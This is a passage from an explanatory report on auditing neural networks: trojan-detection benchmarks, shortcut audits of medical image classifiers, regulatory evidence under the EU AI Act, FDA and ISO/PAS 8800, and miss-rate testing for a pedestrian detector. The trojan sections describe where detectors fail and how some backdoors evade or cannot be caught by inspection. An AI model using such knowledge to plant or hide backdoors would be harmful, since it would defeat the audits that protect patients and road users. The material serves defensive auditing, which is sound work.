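| Natural language processing | 0.95 | 75% |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 24% |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 21% |

On this assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.75 misses three-quarters of the trojans. The detectors could also be confidently wrong. The programme measured this with cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply for confident mistakes. In the third malware round, the detector scored 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by giving every network a 50% chance of having a trojan.

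A second method compared networks weight by weight. It reached an AUC of 0.99 on image classifiers and 0.96 in one round of object detectors, but only 0.52 in a later round of object detectors. Another team's method reached 0.93 in that later round, so the networks contained detectable traces that the weight comparison missed.

Detection also depended on how the test team had made the networks. If all of them began as copies of one public network, a detector could subtract the original weights and examine the changes, which Reese and colleagues say made detection much easier. Training each network from scratch removed this common starting point. Detection also tended to get worse as networks grew, though according to the report, other differences between the networks may contribute.

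There is some evidence that detectors can recognise kinds of trigger they were not trained on. On small networks that classify pictures of clothing, the weight-by-weight method reached an AUC of up to 0.99 when the researchers trained it on one of two triggers, a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested it on the other. But Reese and colleagues found that techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that adapting them took the teams considerable work.

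As the networks grew, the most successful approach was arguably trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that causes a given output. But one such method, TABOR, was among the least useful in Casper and colleagues' survey. A program may be able to use a reconstructed trigger to flag a network even if a person can't make sense of the trigger.

### Filter shapes as evidence

None of these tests used the shapes of spatial filters as evidence of a fault. The last-layer test does not involve spatial filters. Most of TrojAI's simple statistics ignore the order of the weights, so shuffling the weights within each filter would leave those statistics unchanged.

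Zheng and colleagues' σ depends on whether filters resemble one another, but not on which shape they have. If two filters of strength 1 feed a channel, σ is about 1.41 when their shapes match and 1 when they are unrelated. Rearranging the nine weights of every 3×3 filter in the same way only reorders the matrix's columns, so σ stays the same even though an edge filter could become an unrecognisable pattern.

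One TrojAI experiment suggests that detection can work without the filters' shapes. Because the order of a network's units is arbitrary, the researchers sorted all the weights in a layer from smallest to largest before comparing networks. Sorting destroys every filter's shape, but it raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.0 for ResNets trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and from 0.54 to 0.87 for small convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits.

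For ResNets from one of TrojAI's rounds, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, so the positions of their weights carried information. TrojAI's networks typically started from public pretrained ones, which keeps their weights in matching positions. The information lost in sorting could therefore be about which weights had changed rather than about recognisable blurs or edges.

A direct test would be fairly easy to set up. Fields and colleagues examined networks that included MobileNets and ShuffleNets, which both have depthwise filters. Researchers could sort those filters by shape, check whether the mix of shapes or the number of unclassifiable filters differs between clean and trojaned networks, and report detection and false-alarm rates on held-out triggers. Even a good result would not show that the method works against an attacker who freezes the depthwise filters before adding the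 trojan.

### From planted faults to natural ones

A method that finds planted trojans may still miss faults that arise by accident. Casper and colleagues point out that planting a trojan tends to create a strong link between the trigger and the network's output, which probably makes trojans easier to find than accidental faults. An accidental fault may be a slight preference that changes the output only when the rest of the image is ambiguous.

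Both of the competition entries with perfect scores used comparison with a clean network. This method has a more basic limitation, which is that it can miss a fault both networks share. In the mole example, every network trained on the clinic's photographs may learn to rely on rulers. The difference between two such networks' sensitivity to rulers is then roughly zero, so the comparison does not list the fault. A useful comparison would need a network trained on photographs without rulers, and someone would have to notice the rulers before collecting those photographs.

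Weight statistics may also depend on how the fault arose. The last-layer signature appears because images from every class receive the same wrong label. A network that learns to rely on a ruler in the image to separate two kinds of mole would not develop that signature. A classifier trained on examples of trojaned networks could likewise learn the traces of one planting procedure and miss faults that arose in other ways. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that no efficient test can detect some backdoors.

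Planted and natural faults are not always clearly distinct. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a network learns from its data and that an attacker could exploit, such as associating cows with grass. They report that some of the programme's methods can help find these flaws.

Casper and colleagues also found faults that nobody had planted. One of their methods searches a large collection of photographs for images that change the output when pasted into another picture. Pasting in a cat can make a network label an envelope a "carton", and pasting in young children can make it label a tandem bicycle a "tricycle". The researchers then looked for everyday images that would make a network mistake clothing for traffic objects, as a rough stand-in for failing to see a pedestrian. Only one of 1,000 images worked on at least half of the clothing photographs. Such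 faults may be rare, or the method may be poor at finding them. Researchers can confirm the faults a method finds, but unless the faults were planted, they don't know how many it missed.

An auditor learns more from a method's failures on planted faults, because the test conditions are so favourable. If people using a method cannot find a strong trojan even when they know that it exists and which class it produces, their failure to find a subtler fault is little evidence that the fault is absent. Suppose one network in ten has a trojan, and an inspection finds 42% of the trojans, roughly the rate for the best method in the survey, with no false alarms. Among 1,000 networks, the inspection would clear 58 of the 100 with trojans and all 900 without, so a cleared network would still have a 6% chance of containing a trojan, compared with 10% before. For style triggers, which no method helped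 people find, the chance would stay at 10%.

Casper and colleagues are cautious about reading too much into a poor score, because it could reflect the survey's wording or the choice of 12 trojans. Crowdworkers who see ten pictures once may also miss what a specialist would notice after a week with the network. A method that fails such a test could still help in other ways, but a supplier who cites it as evidence that a network has no trojans would need to show that the method can detect them.

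## Audits of working vision systems and the evidence regulators ask for

Nobody has a list of the faults in a working network, so an auditor who suspects a fault needs a separate way to confirm it. Researchers who audited medical networks drew their suspicions from heatmaps, unit responses and the training data, then checked them by altering images and recording how the output changed.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

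Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tested whether such networks could be trusted. They trained their own networks in the same way instead of examining the published ones, mainly using DenseNet-121, a design with regular convolutions. The same training instructions can produce different networks by chance, so the team built and audited hundreds, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

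The training data made shortcuts easy to learn. The 408 X-rays with COVID came from a public collection of figures in scientific papers and other online images, while the 112,120 without it came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. One difference was the style of the laterality marker, a label on the X-ray showing the patient's left or right side.

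The first evidence of a fault came from the networks' outputs on new data. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the original ones, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID came from the same region. To test whether the two collections defined a COVID case differently, DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, but the drop remained.

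The researchers made heatmaps to find out what the networks were using. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also laterality markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then trained a generative adversarial network, which learns to redraw images of one kind so that they pass for another. When it turned negative X-rays into positive ones, it made the lungs cloudier, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and the borders.

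The researchers confirmed this by swapping the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID, and the other marker lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. This comparison matters because heatmaps can mark a hospital tag even when the network ignores it, as Adebayo and colleagues found.

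Testing at another hospital would not have revealed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both image collections. If COVID were more common among men in both places, a network could use sex to help predict COVID, and its accuracy at the second hospital would overstate how well it detected the disease itself.

This audit did not examine filter shapes, and one of its side experiments suggests that doing so could not have helped. The researchers took a DenseNet-121 trained only on ImageNet photographs, froze every layer but the last, and trained a new last layer on the X-rays. The drop at the new hospitals was no smaller. This network's filters had never been trained on X-rays, so they were identical to those of an ordinary photograph classifier. If shortcuts explain the drop here too, the network learned to use them only through the weights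 of its last layer, which has no spatial filters.

An auditor can also find a shortcut without examining the suspect network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If a sharpness detector can tell the positive X-rays in a collection from the negative ones better than chance, then any network trained on that collection could learn to do the same. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Blur and derivative filters are well suited to measuring sharpness, but nearly every vision network has them, so finding them would not show that a network relies on sharpness.

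### Rulers and red skin in a melanoma detector

SemanticLens, a method from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, comes closer to inspecting a network's parts. It describes each unit by what makes it respond, in the following steps:

1. The program finds the images that excite a unit most, typically 30 of them, and crops each to the part that matters.
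2. A second network, such as CLIP, turns each crop into a list of numbers. The average of these lists, u, represents the unit.
3. The auditor writes down concepts in words, such as "ruler", and the second network turns each into a list v of the same length.
4. The program scores the match between unit and concept as cos(u, v) − cos(u, v₀), where v₀ represents an empty text. A score of zero or less means that the concept fits no better than no description at all.
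5. A separate calculation estimates how much each unit contributed to the network's answers.

Dreyer and colleagues examined the units of a VGG-16 that they had trained on a public collection of skin photographs to distinguish melanomas from other marks. Some units matched signs that dermatologists use, such as a blue-white veil. Others matched a measuring scale, blue sticking plasters and reddened skin. The units for plasters and red skin contributed strongly to "not melanoma", while the unit for the scale contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

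The researchers tried two repairs: removing 40 of the 512 units in the last hidden layer, and retraining the network on photographs with artificial rulers, plasters and similar marks added at random. Both made the network slightly more accurate on clean photographs, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%. The researchers then pasted real rulers and plasters into clean test photographs, or gave the skin a reddish tint. Retraining greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to these changes, but the network with units removed was still highly sensitive, and the tint lowered its accuracy on harmless skin marks by more than 20%.

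Reading the units therefore helped to find the cues but was a poor guide to removing them, presumably because other units also carried information about the cues. Red skin had counted towards "not melanoma", so an auditor relying on the unit's description would have expected the tint to make harmless marks easier to classify, but it had the opposite effect. An artificial tint may affect the network differently from naturally red skin.

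Dreyer and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Several of the units that contributed to its answer "ox" matched nothing on their list of concepts. The images that activated these units showed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear with oxen in the training photographs. This partly solves the problem of unknown cues, since an auditor can start with important units that match no expected concept.

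The researchers tested whether the cues affected the output by generating pictures that contained cues but no ox. Pictures with only palm trees, only people or only carts had clearly lower "ox" scores than pictures of real oxen. When all three cues were present, "ox" was among the network's top five answers in more than half of the pictures, so testing one cue at a time would have made the fault look minor.

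SemanticLens inherits the mistakes of the network that supplies its descriptions, and it describes units only by their strongest responses, which are a poor guide to weaker ones. It also does not use filter weights, so it would describe two units in the same way if they responded to the same photographs, even if different filters produced those responses.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) classifies some systems as high-risk, including certain safety-related AI in regulated products. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, draw up technical documentation and ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

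These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed both dates. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Section A of the Act's Annex I. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists medical devices in that section, so the later date would normally apply to a melanoma detector sold as a medical device.

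The duties for such products may also be reduced. The amended Article 2 requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which duties can be limited because existing product law already gives equivalent protection (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The main requirements of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern how a system behaves. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the provider must state the accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. It also covers attacks through poisoned training data and altered inputs, including trojans and adversarial attacks. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. A hospital could do this using error rates and known limitations, without an explanation of any filter.

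Annex IV lists the contents of the technical documentation, which cover the development process, the general logic of the system and its algorithms, and the main design choices, according to the European Commission's *Annex 4*. Point 2(b), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, has the wording closest to a question about weights. The provider must describe what the system is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters".

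In point 2(b), "parameters" more plausibly means the factors that the designers decided the system should take into account than its learned weights, because the word appears among the design choices, after a reference to the system's objective. Learned weights are the usual meaning in machine learning, but that reading would require the maker of a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to explain the relevance of 28.6 million numbers, which nobody can do. The wording does not settle which meaning applies, and a provider could offer a summary of its filters under this point. The summary would describe the design without showing that the system is accurate.

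Annex VII, as adopted in 2024, gives an outside assessor access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, including its weights, but only when other reasonable means of checking compliance have proved insufficient. Even then, a supplier could hand over every weight without explaining any of them.

Cars fall under Section B of Annex I. In Osborne Clarke's amended text, only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk systems in that section, and Article 15 is not one of them. Instead, Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They do this by amending the laws for vehicles and other products. These articles have applied since 27 July 2026, according to EduVerse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The binding accuracy requirements for a car's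 pedestrian detector would therefore come from vehicle law.

### US medical devices and road vehicles

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Its main document on AI is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance from January 2025. It was still a draft in October 2026, but finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final version will not bind manufacturers, who may use another approach if it complies with the law.

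The FDA's draft has separate chapters on data management, model description and development, validation, and monitoring after sale. The FDA also wants evidence on whether a device benefits patients of different race, ethnicity, sex and age similarly. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says developers are expected to describe the model's architecture transparently, validate the model across representative populations, address bias and monitor for changes in performance. An architecture is the layout of a network before training, such as the number of layers and the size of the filters. Describing it does not describe the learned weights, because two networks with the same architecture can be trained to do entirely different things.

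Retraining also limits how long an inspection of the weights stays valid. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the FDA's final guidance, issued in August 2025, on plans for changing a device after approval. Once the FDA approves such a plan, the manufacturer can make the updates it covers without a new application for each. If an update retrains the network, an inspection of the old filters no longer describes the device on sale, and an auditor would have to repeat it, along with any tests the plan requires.

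The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. Manufacturers follow it voluntarily unless a regulator or customer requires it. It supplements two older standards, ISO 26262 on electronic faults and ISO 21448 on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to pick out a person in glare. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by an AI component's inadequate outputs, by systematic errors or by random hardware faults.

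Under ISO/PAS 8800, a manufacturer builds an assurance argument, which links a safety claim to the evidence for it. The evidence can come from requirements, data, tests, safety analysis and operation on the road. A manufacturer could add a survey of filters to the argument, but the specification's stated scope does not require an explanation of learned weights.

### A pedestrian detector at night

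Suppose a manufacturer claims that its pedestrian detector misses no more than 1% of people at night. Before anyone can test this, the manufacturer has to define "night" and "miss". "Night" might mean any time after sunset, on lit and unlit roads. A "miss" might mean failing to report a person within 40 metres for half a second. The claim must also specify the camera, because a different lens or sensor produces different images.

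The core evidence is a count of misses among people the network did not see in training. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the chance of n people passing without a miss would be

0.99ⁿ

If a vision system misses 1% of people, the chance that it misses none of the n people in a test is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A test with 299 people and no misses would therefore support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a claim of 0.1%, the test would need 2,995 people and no misses. Each person must be a separate encounter, since 299 frames of one man crossing a road are closer to a single observation.

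Such a small test would often reject a good detector. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of detecting all 299 people. With 2,000 people, the auditor could allow up to 12 misses at the same confidence level, and that detector would pass about 79% of the time.

The overall rate also depends on who is in the test. Suppose a tenth of the people in the test wear dark clothes on unlit roads and the detector misses 5% of them, but only 0.5% of everyone else. The overall rate is

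0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 0.95%

so the claim holds. On roads where a fifth of people are in the first group, the rate rises to 1.4%, and the claim fails without any change to the network. The auditor therefore needs to know how common each condition is where the cars will drive, and needs enough people from each important group to count its misses separately.

The table lists the evidence an auditor could collect and where reading filters would help.

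| Evidence | What it supports | Could reading filters help? |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among new people at night | The stated rate | Only by suggesting conditions to include |
| Separate counts by clothing, age, lighting and weather | The rate for each group | Only by suggesting conditions to include |
| Pairs of images that differ in one detail, such as a reflective strip | Whether the detector relies on that detail | A little, though unit responses are a better source of ideas |
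| A survey of the weights | That no layer is largely inactive or apparently untrained | Yes, directly |
| A checksum of the network file | That the car runs the network that was tested | No, because an exact comparison is simpler |
| Formal verification | That defined changes to an image cannot cause a miss | No, because the proof needs all the weights |
| Reports from cars on the road | That the rate still holds in use | No |

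Reading filters can suggest a useful test because night images tend to have low contrast and a lot of noise. Take the centred difference filter from the first worked example, and suppose that it runs directly on the camera image. By day, a person who is 40 brightness levels darker than the background gives a response of 20. At night the difference might be only 4 levels, which gives a response of 2. If each pixel also has independent random noise with a standard deviation s, the noise in the response of a filter with weights k has a standard deviation of

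s · √(Σk²)

With s = 3, the noise in the difference filter's output is about 2.1, roughly as large as its response of 2 to the edge. A filter that averages the same difference over three rows still gives 2 for an upright edge but reduces the noise to about 1.2. An auditor who finds only narrow derivative filters in the first layer therefore has a good reason to add dim, noisy images to the test.

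An auditor cannot predict the result of that test from the filters. Later layers may reduce the noise just as well by averaging the responses of neighbouring positions, and the camera's software may already have removed much of it. A network with wide, smooth filters in its first layer could still miss people in dark clothes because the training photographs contained few of them.

An auditor who surveys the weights could also find a layer full of nearly inactive filters, as Gavrikov and Keuper did in many public networks. The auditor should then ask the manufacturer how the layer came to be that way and test the detector more heavily, although networks with many such filters can perform well.

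In formal verification, a program takes one photograph of a person and tries to prove that the detector would still report the person in every version within a defined range, such as all versions up to 20% darker. Testing can check only some of these versions. For a large network, the proof may fail even when the detector is stable, because the estimated effect of a change tends to grow at every layer.

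A proof applies only to variations of the photographs the auditor has. Nobody can mathematically define the set of all images of people at night, so verification alone cannot establish the 1% rate. An auditor could combine the two methods by counting misses in the 2,000 encounters, then reporting how many of the detected people would provably still be detected after a further loss of light.
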